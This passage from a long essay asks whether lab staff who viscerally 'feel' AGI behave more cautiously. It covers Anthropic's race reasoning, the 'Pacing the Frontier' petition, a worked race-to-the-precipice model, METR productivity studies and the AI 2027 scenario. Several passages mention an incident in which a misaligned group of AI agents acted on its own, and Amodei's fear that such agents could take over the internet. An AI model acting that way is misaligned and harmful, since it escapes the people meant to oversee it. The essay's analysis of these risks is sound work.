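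Switching to the quick project can be the right choice. If the employee thinks the yearly chance of AGI is 60 percent, the quick project is worth about 1.3 and the slow one about 1.0. A colleague who thinks she is panicking may disagree with her only about when AGI will arrive.

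## Does felt belief make the labs more cautious or more willing to race?

Suppose two engineers at the same lab both expect AGI in 2028 and take it for granted when they plan. One asks her manager to delay the next training run until the company can check the model properly. The other cancels his holiday so that the run can start early. He is as convinced and as frightened as she is, but he thinks a competitor will train a similar model by spring whatever their lab does, and he would rather his own colleagues got there first.

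Two people at a lab can both believe that AGI is real and draw different conclusions. One thinks the lab should slow down, while the other thinks someone will build AGI, so it had better be their lab. They disagree about whether anyone can stop the competitors or get them to make and keep an agreement.

Say both engineers put the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent if their own lab builds AGI first and 30 percent if a less careful rival does. If rivals are certain to carry on, stopping raises the risk from 20 to 30 percent. If there is a 60 percent chance that everyone else would stop too, stopping lowers the risk to 12 percent. They should favour stopping whenever the chance that a rival goes ahead is below two-thirds. If fear led both to double their estimates, to 40 and 60 percent, the threshold would still be two-thirds.

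The calculation leaves out the benefits of AGI and the chance that racing makes rivals hurry. His argument against stopping also depends on his believing that his employer is more careful than its rivals. If he thought a rival would be just as careful, he would have no reason, by this calculation, to think that stopping raises the risk.

### Anthropic's reasons to stay in the race

In a 2022 memo, a year after he cofounded Anthropic, Dario Amodei told staff that the way AI was developing made him think there was a 20 to 30 percent chance that AGI would destroy humanity or permanently stunt it. Court records revealed the memo, and the Washington Post described it in a November 2026 account of Anthropic's culture, which Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026) quotes at length. The estimate doesn't show when he expected AGI or how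 vividly he imagined it.

The Post's reporters interviewed more than a dozen people who knew Anthropic and found that its staff treated certain beliefs as obvious, including that AI will inevitably surpass humans and that the United States must limit China's AI development. Treating a belief as obvious is close to feeling it, although this is a secondhand description. The first belief also gives the engineer who cancelled his holiday one of the premises he needs, that no one can prevent AI from surpassing humans. The remaining premise comes from a former employee, who said staff thought it was responsible for Anthropic to gain more power because Anthropic would use it responsibly.

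Anthropic chose people who were likely to think this way. Even applicants for back-office jobs had a "culture interview", which one hiring manager compared in a text message to being asked whether you were ready to join a cult. Amodei reinforced these beliefs with essays, long Slack memos and talks to the whole company twice a month. An employee who hears so often that AGI is near and that Anthropic must lead may come to feel the two as a single belief, and never notice that she could hold one without the other.

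Anthropic has also made this argument in public. In a paper about the United States and China in 2028, it contends that democracies must lead in AI so that they can shape the rules for it. It says democracies already have a substantial lead in computing power and mainly need to avoid squandering it.

In February 2026, Anthropic weakened its safety policy by dropping its unilateral commitments to pause, according to the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit whose criticism Constantin (2026) reports in *'Not a safe AI company'*. These commitments applied whatever competitors did. If felt belief were enough to make a company cautious, Anthropic should have held to them more firmly as its models improved. But a company that thinks competitors would carry on regardless has a reason to drop them, and so does a company that will be selling shares to the public nine months later.

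### From pausing alone to pacing together

Four months after dropping those commitments, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, Axios reported. The two decisions are consistent if the company's objection was to pausing while its competitors continued.

Employees at several labs took the same view in a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", published on July 28, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. The petition, reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, says that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally.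 The 1,224 signers did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

That restraint helped attract people with different views. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that survival depended on coordinating to slow down, because nobody was willing to stop alone. A colleague who posts as viemccoy signed despite opposing any halt. Another, Geoff Penington, wrote that he used to wish it were easier to find big improvements in training and now half wished it were harder. Of the published reasons, his is the best evidence of felt belief, because it describes a change in how he reacts to success at his own job. But all three signed the same text, so a signature shows only that someone wants the option of slowing down.

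One count, which used LinkedIn to estimate the size of each workforce, found that the petition's signers made up 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's. The gap between Anthropic and OpenAI fits Jacob Coxon's view that Anthropic's staff take the stakes more seriously. But it is also easier to sign a petition that your chief executive has signed, and Amodei had signed this one. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the petition, and OpenAI helped with the wording. According to Mowshowitz in *AI #179 Part 2*, Altman told reporters that he wouldn't use the word "deceleration" but had talked about "the need to pace it".

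Nate Soares, whose institute warns about advanced AI, thought the petition was too soft. He compared it to engineers who disagree about whether a bridge will collapse issuing a joint statement about how much the bridge could improve commuting. Mowshowitz replied that stronger wording would have lost signatures. Both could be right, because Soares was judging whether the text matched the danger, while Mowshowitz was judging whether it could bring the labs together.

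Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, signed as well. He has argued that no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed. NPR counts him among the researchers who say the global race must slow or stop, which would require companies and governments to coordinate. He also made the prediction behind OpenAI's plan for an automated researcher by March 2028. Because he is asking for limits on every lab, OpenAI can pursue that plan while he argues for an agreement that would delay it.

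Amodei went further in September with an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). In January, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he had criticised people who called for extreme action in 2023 and 2024 without the evidence to justify it. Now he wrote that AI companies had to improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mostly because it was helping to build its successors, and that the Hugging Face incident had shown what a misaligned group of agents might do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the entire internet.

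He may have felt this acceleration as well as measured it. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI* (2026) reports that he called the growth a warning sign, and according to the title of the accompanying video, he admits he didn't appreciate how fast AI would progress. His essay gives a further reason, unrelated to feeling or rivals. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have been almost useless, because researchers couldn't have learned much about controlling strong models from the weak ones they had then. Today's models behave badly in ways that researchers can study, so he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

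His plan has three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, to check its promises and report incidents. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. That step requires it to give up some secrecy and staff time, but it can keep training models as fast as before.

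In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) said that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and that a White House accord had recommended similar steps across the industry. He proposed legislation that would include a limit on how fast AI can improve itself. He still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build AI first, but wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei hardly argues for his claim that AI can turn out well if everyone does their job.

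Nothing the companies have announced shows that their models are improving more slowly. METR's November estimate suggested the opposite, although it covered October, only a month after the first essay. The best example of a lab giving up time is still Anthropic's delay to pretraining, and the company didn't say how long that delay was.

### A race with a price on safety

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman described a small mathematical model in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

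A team gets 1 if it wins without a disaster, 0 if any team causes a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* is enmity. When *e* is 0, a team is as happy for a rival to win safely as to do so itself, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster. The model's solution is an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own.

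If the teams know nobody's capability, including their own, each chooses

s = μ/(ne)

or full safety if that comes to more than 1. With two completely hostile teams and μ at 1, each chooses 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five such teams it is 80 percent. With two teams whose enmity is only 0.5, both choose full safety and there is no disaster. A higher μ makes skill count for more compared with cutting corners, so it makes the race safer.

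When all the teams know each other's capabilities, only the leader's advantage over the second team matters. If that lead is Δ, the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, up to 1. If it chose a higher level, the second team would do better to cut its own precautions and overtake it. Against a completely hostile rival (*e* = 1), a lead of 0.3 leaves a 70 percent chance of disaster, and a lead of 0.1 leaves a 90 percent chance.

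Armstrong and his coauthors were surprised to find that information tends to make the race more dangerous. A team that knows only its own capability chooses a safety level of *c*/(1 + *e*(*n* − 1)), so a team that knows it is weak takes more risk to compensate. For two completely hostile teams with μ at 4, the chance of disaster is zero when they know neither team's capability, about 8 percent when each knows its own, and about 23 percent when each knows both. In some cases, though, more information lowers the risk. If enmity is 0.5 and μ is 1, the risk falls from about 56 to 42 percent when two teams that know their own capabilities learn each other's.

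The model also explains why Amodei wants evaluators inside the labs before anyone agrees on a pace. The two hostile teams each choose a safety of 0.5, which gives each a 25 percent chance of winning safely. If both promised full safety and kept their word, each would have a 50 percent chance, so both should want the agreement. But a team that trusted the other to keep its word could lower its own safety to about 0.82 and raise its chance to about 54 percent. The gain from cheating is small, but if each team expects the other to cheat, they end up back at a safety of 0.5. An evaluator who can see what one company is doing makes it safer for the other to keep its promise.

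The model has no term for felt urgency. Every team in it already assumes that someone will build powerful AI. If the teams thought this only 70 percent likely, and cared about nothing else, all their expected payoffs would shrink by the same proportion, so they would make the same choices.

Real labs also care about ordinary business, which is easy to add. Say there is a probability *p* that the race is really about AGI. Otherwise the product is ordinary software, safety doesn't matter, and the first company to finish gets a commercial prize worth 0.5. With two completely hostile companies that know nobody's capability, and μ at 1, each now chooses

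s = 0.5 − 0.5(1 − p)/p

or zero if that is negative. If both companies' executives state a *p* of 90 percent and act on it, they choose a safety level of about 0.44. If they state 90 percent but plan as though it were 50, they take no precautions at all. So closing the gap between abstract and felt belief could make the labs a good deal more cautious. But even executives who were certain of AGI, and felt certain, would go no higher than 0.5. To get further, they would need fewer competitors, less enmity or an agreement they could enforce.

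Felt belief could also make the race worse by raising *e*, the enmity between the two companies. An executive who vividly imagines AGI under a rival's control may find the rival's victory harder to bear than when she believed in AGI only abstractly. If *e* rose from 0.5 to 1, the companies' safety would fall, even if both felt certain of AGI. The Post's account suggests that something like this could happen at Anthropic, where belief in superhuman AI goes together with the belief that America must hold China back.

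The model leaves out Amodei's main defence of competing, which he calls a race to the top. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. In the model, safety only slows a team down, and another team usually makes the race more dangerous, though there can be exceptions when enmity is low. If good practices attract staff and customers, a careful entrant could make the race safer. Amodei concedes that this works best for the leading company and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. He thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy overall, but nobody can observe how fast its competitors would have moved without it.

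### The case against Anthropic

Many people who once sympathised with Anthropic do not accept that defence. On November 18, the day before the company's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signers say Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control, "yet races to build it first." They also accuse the company of quietly weakening its safety pledges and using its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public. The signers include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI built as fast as possible. Six days after its release, the statement had more than 1,000 signatures, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

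The Center for AI Safety's announcement, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), called Anthropic's attempt to build self-improving AI reckless. Constantin reports the nonprofit's more specific complaint that Anthropic presents recursive self-improvement to investors as a core advantage while warning everyone else about it. The two messages don't contradict each other, since a technology can be both profitable and dangerous.

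Warning about a technology while racing to build it is hypocritical only if stopping would help. Anthropic's defence depends on what competitors would do if it stopped, which the statement doesn't discuss. The signers were unlikely to agree on an answer, because some want AI development to stop and others want it to speed up. The charge that Anthropic weakened its pledges is harder to answer. If it expects competitors to carry on, it might be right to drop a promise to pause, but it had asked people to rely on that promise.

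Anthropic's spokesperson defended the company to Nolan by pointing to its efforts to make AI companies compete on safety, but didn't address the signers' charges one by one. On the day of the listing, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement. In New York that day, Amodei promised to pace the training and release of AI systems, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that they were safe. As the Post reported it, the promise didn't depend on what competitors do. It also included no test that outsiders could use to determine when Anthropic had broken it.

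Critics of pacing see a different motive. In September, the business newsletter Stratechery called Amodei's proposal unrealistic and "mostly geared to political control of AI". Amodei himself admits that some of the steps governments and companies would need to take may be much harder than others. A bad motive would be a reason to let someone else write the rules, even if the agreement could work.

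Karpf (2026) comes to that conclusion in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, while accepting that Amodei's concern may be genuine. He agrees that the race is dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning it when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed slowing it down. The company had made a profit in two consecutive quarters and was telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. A limit on everyone's speed could help it stay ahead. Yet Altman and Elon Musk, whose companies were behind, responded favourably. They may have been as worried as Amodei, or seen little risk in praising a proposal that was not yet a rule.

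### Feeling, premise or incentive

Amodei's record is the best evidence that fear doesn't determine policy. In 2022 he thought AGI was quite likely to ruin humanity, and for the next four years he built a company that trained some of the most capable models in the world. By late 2026 he wanted to slow down. He said the incident and the speed-up had changed his mind, so he may have felt the danger more strongly by then, but he still ruled out a pause because he thought no agreement could stop certain rivals.

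Coxon left the same company frightened but reached a different conclusion. According to NPR, he wrote in the week he announced his resignation that he was optimistic about coordination, because incidents like the one at Hugging Face had made agreements between American labs more viable. He and Amodei both take very capable AI seriously and want the companies to slow down. Their main disagreement is over how much an agreement could achieve. The petition's signers were asking the government to make that question easier to answer.

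So beliefs about rivals explain people's positions better than the strength of their feelings does. Those beliefs are convenient, though, because a company that thinks nobody can stop its competitors has a reason not to stop either. *America First*, an essay published after the petition, challenges the assumption by arguing that only the United States can produce a frontier model, and raises the question of whether the country could therefore slow down without waiting for China. In the race model, too, a larger lead lets the leader take more precautions. Anthropic says that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power, but it has mainly used this to argue for protecting the lead rather than giving up part of it for safety.

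The steps the labs have taken fit their incentives better than their stated beliefs. They have signed a petition, let in evaluators and proposed laws, all of which set them back far less than training models more slowly while a competitor doesn't. Axios estimated in July that roughly 40 percent of the American stock market depended on the story of AI's success, so executives who wanted to slow down would also have to disappoint many investors. Felt belief probably helps explain why people like Penington signed the petition, but it hasn't yet led any lab to accept a lasting disadvantage on its own.

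An enforceable agreement would show how much of this is incentive. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the two governments to discuss one in September. They have since set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but it doesn't limit anyone's speed. If Congress imposed a speed limit on every American lab, and China accepted one that inspectors could check, a company that had raced only because it couldn't trust its rivals should welcome the rules and slow down, while one that had raced for the money would ask for a higher limit.

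## When does the feeling mislead, and what can it cost the person?

Anthropic's argument for slowing the whole field depends largely on the claim that AI is now speeding up its own development. Many engineers at the labs would agree without looking at any data, because they feel faster every day. In 2025, the nonprofit METR tested that feeling on experienced programmers, who worked more slowly with AI but believed they had worked faster.

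### Feeling faster

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, paid 16 developers $150 an hour to work on large software projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as bug fixes, that took about two hours each, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. For each task, a simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI. When they could, most used the code editor Cursor Pro with the Claude models of the time.

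The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and after the study they thought it had cut it by 20 percent. They actually took 19 percent longer with AI than they would have without it. Machine learning experts, some from frontier labs, had predicted a saving of 38 percent.

The slowdown was measured with tools that are now very old, and even for those tools the true figure could have been anywhere from 2 to 39 percent. The developers also knew their own code unusually well, and fewer than half had used Cursor before. But their misjudgement of their own speed is harder to dismiss, because they made it after doing the work.

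METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. According to METR (2026), ten developers from the first trial took 18 percent less time with AI and 47 new ones took 4 percent less, although both results were also consistent with no effect. The true saving was probably larger, because 30 to 50 percent of the developers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to Uber. These developers felt AI's usefulness strongly enough to turn down paid work, which undermined the experiment that could have tested whether they were right.

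The developers had some idea of where AI would help, even if they were poor judges of how much. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a speed-up of 6 percent overall, but 12 percent on the tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

People seem to be worse at judging large gains. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, and their median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. Their median estimate of how much more valuable it made their work was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. Speed and value can differ because someone who uses AI to build an elaborate dashboard in an hour, rather than in days, might not have built it at all without AI. Seven people answered ten times or more to at least two of the questions about value. METR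 could examine the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial, though they may have overcorrected.

The labs have relied on similar answers. In November 2025, heavy users of Claude at Anthropic reported that a new model had doubled their output. Hjalmar Wijk, in a thread quoted by wunan, suspected that this figure was inflated. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) judged the company's staff survey to be little evidence about the overall risk, partly because people answer such questions so inaccurately.

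By the summer of 2026, though, a reader who discounted the staff's enthusiasm and trusted the official number might have underestimated how much AI was speeding up research. Anthropic had reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021–24. Assuming that a line of code was still worth as much as before, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, found that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's output under every economic model he tried. Others at METR disagreed. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version called a factor above two plausible, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted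 that the mid-July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### A story with a year in its title

Before the 1976 US presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. The first group then thought a Carter win more likely than the second group did. Carroll found the same effect with a university football team's coming season. Nobody had learned anything new about Carter or the team. The usual explanation is that people judge how likely an event is partly by how easily it comes to mind, and picturing an event makes it come to mind more easily.

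Trying to imagine something can also make it seem less likely. In a 1985 experiment by Steven Sherman and colleagues, students who tried to picture themselves catching a disease with vague, hard-to-imagine symptoms came away thinking they were less likely to catch it. Someone who tries to picture AGI and gets only "whirling knives", as Carlsmith did, may therefore judge it less probable merely because it is hard to picture, just as someone who pictures it easily may judge it more probable.

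The best-known attempt to make AGI easy to picture is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others. In it, AI takes over all coding and then becomes superintelligent, all within 2027. Readers will probably find these events more believable after finishing it. Some of that change may be justified, since the scenario includes arguments they may not have seen before. The rest is Carroll's effect, in which imagining an event makes it seem more likely. Someone could separate the two by giving half of a group of readers the story and the other half the same arguments without any scenes, then comparing their estimates.

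At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's own median forecast for an "automated coder" was late 2029, later than the year in the title. The term means an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop coding with it. A reader who remembered only the story would have expected such an AI much earlier than Kokotajlo, who helped write it.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) have at least checked their scenario against events. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that progress on their quantitative predictions was about 65 percent of the predicted pace, at which a year of the scenario would take about 18 months. In the summer they raised that estimate to about 75 percent. Most of their qualitative predictions were on schedule.

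Their forecasts moved again during 2026. In the spring, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder earlier, to mid-2028, mainly because time horizons were growing faster than they had thought. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that their timelines had hardly changed. METR then published its estimate that the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. Lifland and colleagues calculated that, if METR was right, AI was speeding up research five months ahead of the scenario. So a reader who was swept up in the story in 2025 for bad reasons may turn out to have had roughly the right year. People who learn that imagination has raised their estimate have reason to go back to the evidence, but the evidence can still support the higher number.

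### Whoever she spoke to last

Some people's sense of how near AGI is depends on who they talk to. In Tsvi's LessWrong dialogue *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, his opponent, Abram, admits that his views have been very influenced by whoever he has talked with most recently. His median estimate for when superintelligence will arrive is decades away after he talks with Tsvi or one other friend, but less than ten years away after he talks with Kokotajlo.

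Abram's friends give him reasons, and he may find each set of reasons convincing while it is fresh, so this isn't quite the information cascade that people have in mind when they use "feel the AGI" as an insult. He also says that *AI 2027* settled him on a shorter timeline by arguing that AI can lag behind people at many things and still become superintelligent quickly, provided that it gets good at AI research. But he had the same four friends all along, so his view shifted from week to week mostly because of which of them he had seen.

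Tsvi complains that confident people won't spell out their reasoning. He thinks most of them rely on an unstated step, that because AI has kept succeeding at new kinds of task, it will soon succeed at original ones too. When he pressed Abram, Abram argued that it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped around human level. Tsvi replied that the models learn mainly from what humans have written, so it would be no coincidence, and Abram agreed. Abram kept his short timeline on other grounds, chiefly that the labs had already changed their training methods twice when the old ones were no longer enough. A feeling picked up over lunch wouldn't normally face this kind of questioning, but a lab employee could test hers by arguing with the colleague who disagrees with her most.

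How much an employee should learn from her colleagues' opinions depends heavily on whether those opinions are independent. Suppose she gives AGI by 2028 a 10 percent chance, and ten colleagues tell her it is near. If each has separate evidence that is twice as likely to turn up if AGI is near as if it isn't, the ten together should raise her estimate above 99 percent. If all ten got the idea from one report with evidence of that strength, her estimate should rise only to 18 percent.

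Something like this happened in November. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collected the forecasts that people had revised after METR's estimate, including those of Lifland's group, Paul Christiano and Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030. It also gave a section to the many sceptics. A lab employee who read all the revised forecasts in one week could easily feel that everyone was reaching the same conclusion, when much of what she read was a reaction to a single document.

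Hardly anyone outside could check that document either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret much of it. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how METR analysed the test results, and fell to 1.4 when it included other labs' models. Still, METR spent 11 weeks on the work and based its figure on what the models could do. It also had staff surveys, but the estimate could hold even if engineers misjudged their own speed, so the 2025 trial is weak evidence against it.

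### Faith and salesmanship

The magazine feature *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time* (Heaven, 2025) opens by asking whether its readers are feeling it. Heaven writes that a conspiracy theory needs a scheme flexible enough to survive when things don't go as planned, and he thinks AGI has one. When GPT-5 disappointed people in the summer of 2025, believers pushed back their dates for AGI and kept believing. He quotes Jeremy Cohen, who studied a community in Arizona whose members thought they were immortal. When some of them died, the others decided that the dead must have done something wrong.

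But a reasonable forecaster should move a date back after a disappointing model. Her credence in the earlier date has fallen, and Heaven would have a better case if she had refused to move it. The people in Arizona never lowered their confidence in anything. Lifland and Kokotajlo published a list of dated predictions, graded them, reported that events were moving more slowly than predicted, and later moved their forecasts to earlier dates. Heaven has a stronger point about people who never say what they expect. No result can disprove "AGI is coming" if nobody has agreed what AGI is, and someone who feels it but can't say what would have to happen by when can't find out that she was mistaken.

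Heaven concedes that the comparison is imperfect and says he doesn't mean to dismiss the field's results. David Krueger, an AI researcher who expected AGI in about five years, told him he had it backwards and that the real article of faith was believing AGI won't happen. Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, draws a similar parallel with belief in the end times, starting from his suspicion of anything that people are this excited about. Excitement is a fair reason to look harder, but it can be justified. It was as intense in the autumn of 2026, when AI had just proved some of the most famous open theorems in mathematics.

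Other critics think the belief is convenient for the people who sell AI. A leaked agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI defined AGI by whether a system could generate $100 billion in profit, according to Tech Policy Press. In an essay summarised in Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?*, James O'Sullivan observes that the loudest prophets of superintelligence are the people building it. The AI Now Institute argues that even those who warn most loudly about existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed the industry up.

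An executive at an AI company told Heaven that AGI always has to be six months to a year away, because if it were further off the company couldn't recruit people from trading firms, and if it were any closer there would be no point. Someone who would say "a year" every year gives listeners no information about when AGI will arrive, so employees who hear it at every company meeting should discount it. But the recruiting motive doesn't make the claim false, and it can't explain why people with nothing to sell, such as Tsvi's friend, expect the same thing.

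### Sutskever's longer timeline

Three years after he led the chants, Sutskever had become one of the more cautious voices in the field. In his November 2025 interview with Patel, he estimated that a system that could learn as well as a person, and then surpass people, was five to twenty years away, or between 2030 and 2045. He thought that the years from 2020 to 2025 had been about making models bigger, and that another hundredfold increase would make a difference without transforming what they could do. He thought further progress would need new ideas. He was also puzzled that models did so well on tests but had so little effect on the economy.

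His change of mind is a warning against treating the intensity of a feeling as evidence about dates, since probably few people felt AGI more intensely than he did in 2022. But it isn't evidence that the longer timeline is right. By 2025 he was running a company built on the bet that research matters more than size, so he had a commercial reason to say so, and his old colleagues had a commercial reason to say the opposite.

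Much of what doubters said in 2025 has dated quickly. Abram complained that when he asked a model to prove a new theorem, its proof usually assumed the conclusion, and that newer versions only made the mistake harder to spot. About a year later, models were proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations. Coding agents spread through the industry within months of Sutskever's interview. His own range could still prove correct, because it doesn't begin until 2030.

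The better reasons for restraint now come from work that a computer can't check. Labs improve their models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. This works well when a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, and much less well when success is vague or slow to appear. Models failed to design useful evaluations for METR and were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, as Newsroom America reports. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, said he wasn't surprised. The weakness may not last, since Kinniment and colleagues conclude that the abilities that matter for AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

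In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research. But they think that people and organisations will adapt more slowly, and that this will determine how quickly AI has its effects. If they are right, the economist with the ten-year study could feel the AGI and be correct about when it arrives, and her call centres could still be open some years afterwards.

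All this suggests that the feeling is most likely to be stronger than the facts support in people who mainly see AI do the kind of task it does best, such as an engineer who spends her day handing code to agents. When she feels that AI will soon do everything, she is extrapolating from coding to jobs she has never watched it attempt. Someone whose work consists of judging what is worth doing sees AI at its weakest, so for them the feeling may be too weak.

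### What it did to Nathan

Even an accurate feeling can be bad for the person who has it. Soon after Carlsmith argued that people should bring their gut into line with their considered beliefs, a student named Nathan replied with *A note of caution on believing things on a gut level*. About six months earlier, he had come to believe on a gut level that he would one day die, probably well before he wanted to. In the same period, he also began to feel what he already believed about transformative AI and the risk that AI would end humanity.

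He became depressed. His motivation to work fell dramatically, and he grew less interested in helping others and more interested in protecting himself. He deferred exams, expected a somewhat lower degree mark, and ran his university's effective altruism group badly. He also thought less clearly and became substantially worse at judging which problems most deserved attention, although feeling the stakes might be expected to improve that judgement. But he also examined his beliefs about AI much more closely and engaged quite deeply with some philosophical questions. He later wrote that his views on AI safety were somewhat better as a result, but that the gain was fairly small and not worth the harm.

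Nathan gives several reasons not to generalise from his case. He has a history of ruminative OCD, a form of obsessive-compulsive disorder in which a person can't stop going over distressing thoughts, and he advises almost everyone else who has it to leave unpleasant beliefs abstract. Other things were going wrong in his life. He also had little to gain from feeling the belief, because he had always been good at acting on conclusions he didn't feel. It is impossible to tell how much of the damage came from his feelings about AI, because the fear of death began at the same time. Most of what he describes is fear of catastrophe, so someone who came to feel that AGI was near but expected it to go well might have had a much easier six months.

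Nobody appears to have counted how often this happens. One person who replied to Nathan knew of others whose mental health had suffered after they took in pessimistic beliefs about AI. The person didn't know what to recommend, because staying detached from such beliefs and being fully in touch with them both seemed bad.

In a short, sympathetic reply, Carlsmith said that how to handle one's gut in practice and what it would be accurate to feel are separate questions, and that both deserve attention, though his essay had dealt mainly with the second. Nathan agreed in principle, but he didn't think the two had stayed separate for him. On balance, he wrote, feeling his beliefs had made him worse at forming true ones. This is a harder objection for Carlsmith than the depression, because it concerns accuracy.

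Nathan also warns briefly that people are bad at predicting their own feelings. He mentions Charles de Gaulle, who found after being shot in the First World War that he had no fear of death. Carlsmith argues that people should predict how they will react to more powerful AI and let that guide them now. If the economist is as bad at this as most people, she may be wrong about the alarm she expects to feel in three years, and she could make herself miserable today to match a reaction she would never have had.

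Feelings help people choose. Sutskever told Patel about a man who lost his emotions through brain damage and then spent hours deciding which socks to wear. But Nathan had no such trouble before he felt his belief about AI. He already took AI into account when he decided what to work on, so he was ready to act in a way that many people with short timelines aren't, and the dread made him less so. He said he wasn't telling anyone to change their beliefs about AI, only that people who can act on a belief without feeling it may be better off not feeling it. For someone like that, a question about AGI at the top of a grant application would provide most of the feeling's intended benefit.
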